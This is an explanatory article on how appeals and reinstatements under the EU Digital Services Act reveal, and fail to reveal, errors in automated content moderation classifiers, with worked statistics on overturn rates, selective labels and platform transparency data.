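# What Appeals and Reinstatements Reveal About Errors in Automated Content Moderation

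## How automated moderation and appeals work

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules. The platform may delete a post, show it to fewer people, cut off the money it earns or suspend the account behind it. Software does most of this on the largest services. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day from Facebook and Instagram, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025.

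Platforms moderate so much content that even a low error rate produces many mistakes, and they let users contest decisions. A user's request for review is an appeal; EU law calls an appeal to the platform itself an internal complaint. If the reviewer changes the decision, that is a reversal, and if a removed post or suspended account comes back, that is a reinstatement. Reversals make the record of appeals one of the few public sources of evidence about how the software fails. This evidence is limited because users appeal only some of the mistakes, and a reversal can have causes unrelated to the software.

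### From upload to removal

When someone posts a photograph to Instagram, a classifier scores roughly how likely it is to break a given rule, such as the one on nudity. A classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that converts this prediction into an action, which may be deletion, demotion (fewer people see the post) or a place in the queue for human review. A threshold on the score separates these outcomes. Under the policy in Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and sends less certain cases to people.

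Meta ranks the posts in that queue by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, rather than by when they arrived. It then uses the reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers. Posts that the software deletes outright never enter the queue, so there is no human judgement of them to use in training unless the owner appeals or the company happens to sample the post.

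Some automated removals don't require a new prediction about whether a post breaks the rules. Platforms store fingerprints of known items in matching banks and automatically remove new copies. The Oversight Board is an independent body of human rights experts that rules on Meta's decisions. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) explains that human reviewers decide whether an item in one of Meta's banks breaks the rules, and software applies their decision to every match, so one mistaken entry affects all the copies. It is also hard to decide how close a match must be. Meta illustrates this with three images: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose matching standard removes the third image along with the others,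 while a strict one misses the screenshot.

Language models are a recent addition to the process. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta's January 2025 announcement that it had begun using them for "a second opinion" on some content before acting. By March 2026 the company was moving to more advanced systems, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a phased rollout. The new systems cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. These gains are large, but the tests measured performance only on the content their designers included.

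The platform holds the records that would best explain a removal: the score, the threshold in force that day and any match in a bank. EU law does not require it to publish them case by case.

### From notice to outside review

After the removal, the owner of the photograph receives a notice. In the European Union, this notice is a statement of reasons, required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges platforms to explain moderation decisions, offer appeals and publish data on both. The platform also sends the statement to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the database holds only metadata, so nobody can trace an entry back to a particular post or user. Outsiders can therefore count removals but cannot check them. The label that marks a decision as automated is also unreliable, since Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary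 reports but classed none of their database entries as fully automated.

The owner can then appeal for a second review, which a person does not always carry out. In a case about a video of a strike during Israeli military operations in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that Meta had removed the video and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review at either stage. Meta now promises that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but that promise does not cover appeals over a single post.

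The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets reporting templates that require platforms to publish how many complaints ended with the first decision upheld, partially reversed, reversed or "omitted" (no ruling, for instance because the user withdrew), along with the median time in hours. Platforms sort complaints by what the user is contesting, such as a removal or an account suspension. The templates have no row for the policy, the language or whether software made the original decision. This is a serious gap for anyone studying classifiers, because their failures tend to show up in narrow groups of decisions, such as those in one policy area and one language during one period.

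If the appeal succeeds, the platform reinstates the photograph. It may also reinstate it without an appeal if it finds the error itself. If the appeal fails, a Facebook or Instagram user can turn to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. A user in the EU can go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court. The Board publishes its reasoning and describes the post at issue, so each decision is far more informative than any entry in the database. However, the Board chooses its cases, so they are not a random sample.

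### Misgeneralization and the other causes of a reversal

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture with a Portuguese title to Instagram to teach people the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Software detected and removed the picture without human involvement, although the company's rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. Meta, then called Facebook, restored it only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

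In the standard picture of misgeneralization, a classifier works as intended on data like its training data but follows a different, unintended rule on other data. Suppose that nearly all the bare breasts in a training set appear in photographs that the rules forbid. Then "remove forbidden nudity" and "remove bare breasts" give the same answer on almost every example, so training does little to favour one over the other. The two rules give different answers on a medical picture that the rules allow. Such a picture is off-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data, in this case in topic. Other content may differ in dialect, format or date.

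That account is an inference when applied to the Brazilian case. The Board found that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" on the image, but this finding concerns the software's behaviour, not its training data. One could also argue that the classifier did what its builders wanted, which was to find nudity, and that the mistake was letting a nudity score trigger removal under a rule with exceptions. Either way, the software enforced something other than the written rule. In July 2021, Meta responded by improving how Instagram picks up contextual signals such as text on the image. The Oversight Board reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed. The figure does not show how many of those complied with the rules.

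An unclear rule may also explain the error in the same case. The notice cited Instagram's guidelines, which implied a ban on such pictures, while Facebook's more permissive standard also applied to Instagram. Rules also change, so a reviewer may restore in May a post that broke the rule in force in March. The Board once overturned the removal of a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", even though it accepted that the removal may have been consistent with a strict reading of Meta's bullying rule. A reversal like that is a criticism of the rule and how strictly Meta applied it, and provides almost no evidence about a classifier.

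Reviewers also disagree with one another. When Meta estimates how often its removals are correct, it may have two people label the same item and bring in a third if they differ, according to Meta's *Precision*. An appeal can amount to another such review, and on a borderline post the new reviewer will sometimes reverse a decision that a colleague would have upheld. Software bugs cause a separate kind of error. A faulty release might attach one post's score to another post, or delete a whole batch regardless of the scores. In that case the classifier is sound, and the errors stop when engineers fix the code.

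Companies accept some errors on purpose. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board, this led to fewer missed violations but also to the drastic removal of innocent posts. This can happen even when a classifier has not misgeneralized. Suppose its scores are accurate, so that half of all posts scoring 50 per cent break the rules. If the company lowers the removal threshold from 90 to 50 per cent, the software will start deleting posts that are as likely as not to be fine, and many of them should be reinstated on appeal.

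Users can also supply evidence that the software never had. Meta lets people who appeal a hate speech removal explain what they meant by the post. In February 2024, it received more than seven million such appeals. Eight in ten people who appealed used this option, and of those, one in five said they were raising awareness and one in three said the post was a joke. These explanations may be untrue, and it is easy to claim that a post was a joke. If an explanation is true but nothing in the post indicated it, the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available.

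A reversal alone gives very little evidence of its cause. Misgeneralization is a more likely explanation when the errors cluster in one topic, dialect or format, the rule and the threshold have not changed, and several reviewers independently agree that the posts did not break the rule.

### Precision, recall, appeal rate and overturn rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 75 of the removals, and reviewers decide all 75. The numbers are invented.

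| | Broke the rules | Did not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Removed and appealed | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Reversed on appeal | 3 | 24 | 27 |

Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. The other 100 are wrongful removals. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that users appeal, here 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5 per cent. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that end in reversal, here 27 out of 75, or 36 per cent. That is far above the 10 per cent of removals that were wrong, because users who appeal are not a random sample. Three of the 27 restored posts had broken the rules, and 76 wrongful removals still stand, 70 because nobody appealed them and six because reviewers upheld them.

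Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the platform removed. Calculating it requires the number of missed violations (rule-breaking items that stayed up), which is not in the table. If there were 600 missed violations, the platform removed 900 of 1,500 rule-breaking posts, and recall is 60 per cent. Appeals against removals cannot reveal any of those 600.

A platform can read the totals on the right directly from its logs. The two middle columns are harder to fill in because someone has to determine which posts broke the rules. Meta has people relabel samples of the content it has acted on, then publishes a range that reflects a 95 per cent confidence interval. This method avoids the bias of looking only at appeals, but it would not catch a misreading of the rules that Meta's labellers share.

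The DSA uses the word "accuracy", which Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, find too vague to be useful. Taken literally, it means correct decisions divided by all decisions, and since most posts are harmless, nearly any system scores well. If the 1,000 removals came from a pool of one million posts, the platform's 700 errors (100 wrongful removals and 600 missed violations) would give it an accuracy of 99.93 per cent. A platform that removed nothing would score 99.85 per cent. Wei and colleagues argue for reading the term as precision and recall, partly on legal grounds: a wrongful removal of lawful speech interferes with freedom of expression, a missed violation leaves harmful material up, and a single figure hides which way a platform errs.

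### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duties described below come from the Council of the EU's version of the law as adopted. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, why that ground applies to the content, how the user can seek redress and, where applicable, whether automated tools were used to detect the content or help make the decision. The requirement does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (spam) or when the platform has no contact details for the user.

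Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform then left up have the same right, so reversing a decision can also mean removing a post. If a complaint shows sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article does not require a person to review every post afresh or specify how much supervision is enough.

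Under Article 21, a user may take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

Article 15 requires public reports, at least once a year, on the number of complaints, the basis for them, the decisions taken, the median time to reach those decisions and the number of reversals. The reports must also include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language for which they used automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the first reports to use the common templates, Snapchat,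 TikTok and YouTube gave the breakdown by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The European Commission has since made the accuracy duty more specific. Under its templates, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, which is close to what Wei and colleagues proposed. The instructions specify all three "for automatically removed content", but recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone, because it also depends on how much rule-breaking material the platform left up. Platforms have to estimate that amount, and they can choose their own method as long as they describe it.

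## What an overturn rate can and cannot prove

A platform's overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the classifier is wrong, so a worse classifier can easily have a lower overturn rate than a better one. This makes the overturn rate an unreliable measure of error, although *dsa appeals do they work*, a blog analysis of the EU reports, calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

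### How the rate depends on who appeals

Suppose for now that the people who review appeals are always right, so an appeal succeeds exactly when the removal was wrongful. Write p for the classifier's precision, w for the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, and r for the share of rightly removed users who appeal. Of all removals, a fraction (1 − p)w are wrongful and appealed, and a fraction pr are correct and appealed. Therefore:

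overturn rate = (1 − p)w / [(1 − p)w + pr]

Here are two invented classifiers that each remove one million posts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97% | 90% |
| Wrongful removals | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly removed users | 3,000 (10%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Appeals by rightly removed users | 1,940 (0.2%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| Overturn rate | 61% | 18% |
| Wrongful removals that nobody appeals | 27,000 | 98,000 |

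Classifier B makes more than three times as many mistakes as A, but its overturn rate is less than a third of A's. The raw count of reversals also wrongly makes B look more accurate, with 2,000 for B and 3,000 for A.

The reason is easier to see in odds, which are successes divided by failures. The formula then becomes a product:

overturn odds = [(1 − p) / p] × (w / r)

The term (1 − p)/p describes the classifier, giving the odds that a removal was wrongful, while w/r is how many times likelier wronged users are to appeal than other users. For A, the product is 3/97 × 50, or about 1.55. For B, it is 1/9 × 2, or about 0.22. A low appeal rate does not distort the overturn rate by itself, because halving appeals in both groups leaves w/r unchanged. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if both groups are equally likely to appeal (w = r), and there is little reason to expect that.

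Someone who knows only the 61 per cent overturn rate cannot calculate the precision, because it also depends on how much likelier wronged users are to appeal than correctly moderated ones. The precision would be 39 per cent if both groups appealed equally often, 76 per cent if wronged users were five times likelier to appeal, 97 per cent at fifty times and 99.7 per cent at five hundred.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 removals, perfect reviewers would have produced an overturn rate of 40 per cent instead of 36.

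Rates are also hard to compare across platforms because each platform may define them differently. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 per cent while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4 per cent. The two rates may not measure the same thing, so we cannot conclude from them that Instagram's software erred six times as often.

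### Selective labels

Other fields had this problem long before platforms published appeal statistics. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named it and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge's decision determines which outcomes the court observes, so the observed cases are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in lending, where nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

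In moderation, the missing label is a careful judgement of whether a post broke the rules. Appeals supply it only for a small group of removals that users select. One cautious response, which D'Amour explains for the lending case, is to assume that every unseen case went one way, then the other, and report the range. For classifier A, reviewers found 3,000 removals wrongful and 1,940 correct, and nobody checked the other 995,060, so its precision could be anywhere from 0.2 to 99.7 per cent. For B, the range is 0.9 to 99.8 per cent. These ranges are valid but almost useless for comparing the two classifiers, and B, the worse one, has the higher upper limit.

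Medical statisticians have a way to narrow the range. Doctors usually biopsy patients with abnormal scans and seldom biopsy the rest, which distorts estimates of the scan's accuracy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an example. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91 per cent. The correction scales each group up to its full size, giving about 67 cases among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, which lowers the scan's estimated detection rate to about 57 per cent.

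This works if the scan result is the only thing that affects who gets a biopsy. The equivalent assumption for appeals is that users who appeal are typical of all users whose posts the software removed. For classifier A, that assumption would turn a 61 per cent overturn rate into an estimate of 607,000 wrongful removals, when there are 30,000. Users decide whether to appeal partly based on things the platform's records may not show, such as what they meant by a post. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the general case in which whoever selects the cases sees more than the record contains. It derives only a range of possible answers for that case. To get an exact answer, it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded data and that every kind of case has some chance of receiving one.

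De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when no information is hidden. For instance, if nobody in some group of users ever appeals, there are no cases from that group to weight more heavily.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can observe what happens when those defendants are released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that the bail research relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. A single classifier with a single threshold does not vary in leniency. Appeal reviewers do, but they see only the removals that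 users appealed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody appealed

One possible way around this is capture-recapture, which researchers use to count populations that no single list covers. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two lists, which multiplies their lengths and divides by the number of entries on both. A platform has two lists of wrongful removals, one from appeals and one from an audit in which staff re-examine a random sample. The formula requires that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other, and that all cases have the same chance of appearing.

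Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject the method for moderation because both conditions fail. Users are more likely to appeal an obviously wrong removal, and auditors are more likely to recognise it. Suppose half of classifier A's 30,000 wrongful removals are obvious and half are subtle, and that all 3,000 successful appeals concern obvious ones. An audit of 10,000 removals will contain about 150 obvious errors and 150 subtle ones. If the auditors recognise every obvious error but only 50 of the subtle ones, their list has 200 entries, and about 30 of those are also on the appeals list. The formula gives 200 × 3,000 / 30, or 20,000 wrongful removals, which is a third below the true number.

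The audit alone would have given the same estimate, since 200 errors in 10,000 removals is 2 per cent. The appeals added only noise. With 25 matches instead of 30, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 24,000. The direction of the error is familiar from other fields. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that lists which tend to catch the same cases lead to underestimates, and that researchers cannot test the method's assumptions directly. More lists can sometimes help, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that no method can recover the total if the lists are "irreparably dependent". A platform could use the rulings of out-of-court dispute bodies as a third list, but these also cover only decisions that people chose to contest.

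A more direct approach is to estimate the share of wrong decisions that users do not appeal. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Schwemer's *Decision Quality and Errors in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes this because complaint counts miss unappealed errors. If reviewers are always right, the platform can estimate wrongful removals by dividing reversals by w, the share of wronged users who appeal. Classifier A's 3,000 reversals imply 30,000 wrongful removals if w is 10 per cent, but 60,000 if it is 5 per cent and 15,000 if it is 20. To learn w, the platform has to find wronged users who did not appeal, which means checking a random sample of removals. That sample already gives an estimate of precision, so Schwemer's approach is most useful when a platform can borrow w from an earlier audit and has reason to think it has not changed.

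### What reversals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, avoid estimating the silent share. Their paper is theoretical and contains no platform data. It starts from the fact that a genuine reversal is the platform's admission that a removal was wrong under its own rules. The number of genuine reversals therefore cannot exceed the number of wrongful removals, whoever appeals. If few wronged users appeal, reversals will be far fewer than wrongful removals, but they still give a valid lower bound.

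For the overturn rate to be a reliable lower bound on the share of removals that were wrong, each reversal must belong to the set of removals under study, and no removal may count twice. If a platform divides the reversals it recorded in May by the removals it made in May, some of those reversals will concern posts removed in April, and the bound fails. The second reviewer must also judge the same evidence under the same version of the rules and with the same strictness. A post restored because its owner supplied new context, the policy changed or the company wanted to be generous does not show that the original decision was wrong. Finally, the reviewer's reversals must be correct. If a reviewer upholds a wrongful removal, the bound still holds but is looser.

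Real records will not meet these conditions perfectly, so the paper allows for a share ε of reversals that are not genuine:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

Suppose a platform commits in advance to 97 per cent precision for a particular set of removals, which allows an error rate of 3 per cent. It removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7 per cent. If all the reversals are genuine, the platform missed its target, and this is clear without drawing a sample. The conclusion holds as long as more than 30,000 of the reversals are genuine, so it fails only if ε, the share that are not genuine, reaches about 36.2 per cent. Publishing this break-even value lets readers judge whether that many reversals could have been mistaken or unrelated to the original decision.

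The check also works before all the appeals are in, because a partial count of reversals is still a lower bound. In this example, the breach would show after about 64 per cent of the reversals had arrived. For a platform that will eventually have 150,000 reversals, a breach of the same budget would show after 20 per cent.

The check's weakness is that it may rarely find anything. Classifier B has an error rate of 10 per cent, more than three times the 3 per cent budget, but its 2,000 reversals are only 0.2 per cent of removals. More than 30 per cent of its wronged users would have to appeal and win for reversals to exceed the budget, and only 2 per cent appeal. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method would be correct but useless if reversals were far below error budgets everywhere. They insist that finding no breach does not show that a classifier is within its budget. If only 2 per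 cent of removals are open to appeal, for example, reversals can never exceed a 3 per cent budget, and the platform should report the check as uninformative.

The platform also controls most of the inputs to this check. It can avoid failing by rejecting more appeals, which lowers the overturn rate without correcting any errors. The check also needs an accuracy target to test, but the DSA only requires platforms to publish the accuracy they achieved, not to commit to a level beforehand. If a platform defined accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, the check would be circular because it would compare the complaint record with itself.

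### A ceiling on recall

Successful appeals against removals give no information about missed violations, but user reports do. If someone reports a post that the platform had left up, and the platform then removes it on the same evidence and under the same rules, it has admitted a miss. These confirmed misses are a lower bound on all misses, which gives an upper bound on recall:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

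Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform with one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall cannot exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7 per cent. If 47,000 of the removals were reversed and are no longer counted as correct, the maximum falls to 87.2 per cent. Either way, a platform with a 95 per cent recall target has fallen short. The calculation can discount a share of the confirmed misses that may not be genuine, as it can with reversals.

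This ceiling can be easier to exceed than the error budget. When nearly all removals are correct, confirmed misses equal to about 5.3 per cent of removals are enough to rule out 95 per cent recall. But the ceiling is also easier to miscalculate, because the calculation has to include every correct removal of that type of content, however it was made. If a classifier removes one million posts and a separate spam sweep removes another 500,000 from the same category, leaving out the sweep makes recall look worse than it is. Recall can also look too low when the amount of rule-breaking material falls, since removals may drop while reports about older posts continue to arrive.

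### Comparing reversals with an audit

Agarwal and colleagues write that the first check they built, which compares reversals with a platform's audit of its removals, does not work. The audit estimates wrongful removals with a margin of error. If reversals exceed the upper end of that margin, something is clearly wrong, and the check attributes the problem to the classifier.

Suppose 6 per cent of the one million removals are wrongful. Genuine reversals cannot exceed 60,000, and a sound audit will normally put its upper limit for wrongful removals above that number. If the classifier gets worse and 15 per cent are wrongful, genuine reversals cannot exceed 150,000, and the audit's upper limit will normally be above that too. An alarm that depends on reversals exceeding the audit's upper limit will therefore not normally go off, however bad the classifier becomes.

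The alarm can sound only if the true number of wrongful removals is above the audit's upper limit or one of the counting assumptions is false. If the assumptions hold and the limit has 97.5 per cent confidence, the true number exceeds the limit at most 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the classifier's precision. An alarm is therefore evidence about the measurement. The auditors may have sampled the wrong population or misread the rules, or the appeals table may contain posts that engineers restored in bulk after a faulty release. These problems are worth finding, but they don't show that the classifier is failing. The error-budget check avoids this problem because its target is fixed in advance and does not change when quality falls.

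Comparing reversals with the audit's central estimate could still detect some cases of poor quality, but in the borderline case it could raise a false alarm about half the time. Neither comparison would reveal a misunderstanding that everyone shares. If the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a dialect in the same way, the auditors will find high precision and the reviewers will reject valid appeals, which keeps the overturn rate low.

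### From wrongful removals to misgeneralization

Even a proven excess of wrongful removals does not show that a classifier misgeneralized. Misgeneralization is a difference in error rates between familiar and off-distribution content, so testing for it requires measuring those rates on separate slices of content. Agarwal and colleagues define a slice narrowly, by policy area, market, language, part of the product, model version, enforcement path and time window.

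Overturn rates give only a lower bound on errors, which is not enough to compare error rates between languages. Suppose a platform reverses 8 per cent of removals in a regional dialect and 1 per cent in the standard language. At least 8 per cent of the dialect removals were wrong, but the error rate in the standard language could be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. To show that the dialect has the higher error rate, an analyst also needs an upper limit on the rate in the standard language, and only a sample of removals can provide one without assumptions about who appeals.

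Overturn rates can help if the analyst makes one such assumption. In the odds formula, w/r cancels when it is the same in two slices, and the ratio of their overturn odds then equals the ratio of their error odds. It is more plausible that w/r changed by a similar factor in two languages over a few weeks than that it was equal in both. Suppose that after a platform installs a new model, the overturn rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent in the dialect and from 20 to 25 per cent in the standard language. The overturn odds have then risen by a factor of 2.67 in the dialect and 1.33 in the standard language. If appeal behaviour and reviewers' habits changed w/r by the same factor in both, the odds of a wrongful removal doubled in the dialect relative to the standard language. This calculation requires the model version and date of each removal.

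The assumption can fail for reasons as simple as a redesigned appeal form. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which some users had to complete an extra process before human moderators considered their appeals. Moderators granted similar numbers of appeals in that group (42) and the control group (48), and users whose first messages looked more promising were more likely to finish the process. If a platform counts only completed appeals, a step like this raises the overturn rate without changing the original decisions. If the platform introduces the step in one language first, the higher rate could be mistaken for a classifier failing in that language.

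Policy changes are easier to rule out, at least for someone with access to the posts, because reviewers can judge a sample of old removals against the policy in force on the day of removal. Threshold changes can be detected from the classifier's scores. When a company lowers the removal threshold from 90 to 50 per cent, the additional mistakes will have scores between 50 and 90. Mistakes that score above the old threshold and cluster in one dialect are much better evidence of misgeneralization, because a misgeneralizing classifier can give high scores to posts that don't break the rules. The analyst also has to set aside errors caused by matching banks and software bugs. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff, classes the bugs as technical errors.

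Another possible explanation is that rule-breaking is rarer in one slice. A classifier might remove 90 per cent of rule-breaking posts and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones in every language. If 1 per cent of posts in a language break the rules, then among 100,000 posts it correctly removes 900 and wrongly removes 99, for a precision of 90 per cent. In a language where only 0.1 per cent break the rules, it correctly removes 90 and wrongly removes 100, so precision falls to 47 per cent even though the classifier treats harmless posts the same way in both languages. Lower precision and the higher overturn rate that would probably follow are therefore weak evidence of misgeneralization unless the analyst also knows what share of all harmless posts the software removed.

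The labels may also be wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises checking whether a gap between groups is real or comes from biased labels or selection, and warns that purely observational data cannot reveal biased labels. Checking the labels for a dialect means giving a random sample of removals, including ones that nobody appealed, to fluent reviewers who do not know what the classifier or the first appeal reviewer decided.

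Little of this is possible from published data, because the EU's complaint tables do not separate languages or policies. The accuracy tables do include figures by language. In those for the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found figures for all 24 official EU languages from Facebook and Instagram, 22 from LinkedIn and seven from X. A difference between languages could show where to look for misgeneralization, but it could equally come from a lower rate of rule-breaking or from reviewers who know one language less well.

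## What platforms report about appeals and reversals

In the first two years of the DSA, users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these disputes were probably about the platforms' own rules, because platforms based 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their terms and conditions.

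The total combines reports that platforms compiled differently. Formats, categories and reporting periods varied until common templates took effect in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Some figures also covered more than one service. Meta says in its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) that it could not always separate Instagram's data from that of its other products.

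### The first reports on common templates

In February 2026, platforms published the first harmonised reports, which cover the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blog analysis quoted earlier, adds up the complaint figures filed by the largest platforms and search engines. These services decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the contested decisions, or 39 per cent.

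The rise from 30 to 39 per cent is not good evidence that moderation got worse. The Commission published its figure shortly before the harmonised reports were due, so it probably rests on older reports with different counting rules. The 39 per cent also leaves out Google Search, which logged more complaints than any other service (17.8 million) but disclosed no outcomes. Including those complaints would put the combined rate anywhere from 28 per cent, if Google rejected them all, to 56 per cent, if it granted them all.

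From the same reports, Trujillo and colleagues also collected the number of decisions each platform made on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. Dividing the blog's complaint counts by these numbers gives a rough appeal rate for the large social platforms.

| Service, July to December 2025 | Own-initiative decisions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 decisions | Share reversed | Reversals per 100 decisions |
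|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46% | 2.8 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7 | 36% | 2.4 |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 12% | 0.08 |

YouTube and Snapchat overturn a similar share of appealed decisions, but YouTube reverses about eleven times as large a share of all its decisions. The difference comes almost entirely from the appeal rate, since Snapchat's users contest fewer than one decision in a hundred. That low rate could reflect either better classifiers or users who care less about losing a post.

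The last column is not a lower bound on wrongful removals, because some complaints are about decisions from before July and some are about reported posts that the platform left up.

The number of decisions is uncertain too. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with the entries they sent to the EU's public database, which should describe the same activity. TikTok reported 259 million own-initiative decisions but sent 169 million to the database. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and sent 0.69 million. Snapchat's appeal rate would be 19 per cent instead of 0.7 if it were calculated from the database figure. The comparison cannot establish which source is more accurate. Snap also issued a revised report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), about a month after the original.

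Comparisons over time have a similar problem. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 for breaking its Community Guidelines, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). It reported about 112 million removals for the second half, but Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* explains that this figure includes comments for the first time, along with videos, live streams, ads and product listings. People may be less likely to appeal the removal of a comment than the removal of a video. If so, counting comments would lower TikTok's appeal rate even if users behaved the same way as before.

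The second harmonised reports came out in August 2026. Social Media Today reported that TikTok counted about 104 million removals in the first half of that year, and that software made 94.1 per cent of them without human review. Appeals are therefore one of the main ways human judgement could enter the process.

### Why overturn rates range from 10 to 94 per cent

Shopping services had the highest reversal rates in the blog's tabulation. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions that users contested, Google Shopping 90.3 per cent and Amazon 67.1 per cent. Together the three accounted for about 7 per cent of the decided complaints but about 16 per cent of the reversals.

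The reports do not explain why shopping services reverse so many decisions, but the type of content is a plausible reason. A marketplace may take down a listing because a safety certificate is missing or a product description is incomplete. When the seller supplies what is missing, the platform restores the listing and records a reversal, even though the first decision was correct. SHEIN could therefore have a 94 per cent overturn rate even if its software is accurate. A seller also has money at stake and may know exactly which document is needed, whereas someone whose joke about a politician was removed can only argue about what it meant.

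Rates also depend on what a platform counts as an appeal. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, breaks down its figures for the second half of 2025 in more detail than most. It approved 3,488 appeals from users whose posts or accounts it had restricted, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. The approval rate is 42 per cent with the duplicates included and 47 per cent without them. The difference is much larger for appeals from people whose reports Tumblr had not acted on. Automattic approved one of these, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid, mostly because people had used the appeal form to report something new. The approval rate is under 1 per cent with the invalid submissions included and 11 per cent without them.

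The EU templates allow some variation of this kind. Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest was the only one of eight social platforms to report any partial reversals. The other seven probably recorded such cases under another heading, since it seems unlikely that they never partly reversed a decision across tens of millions of complaints.

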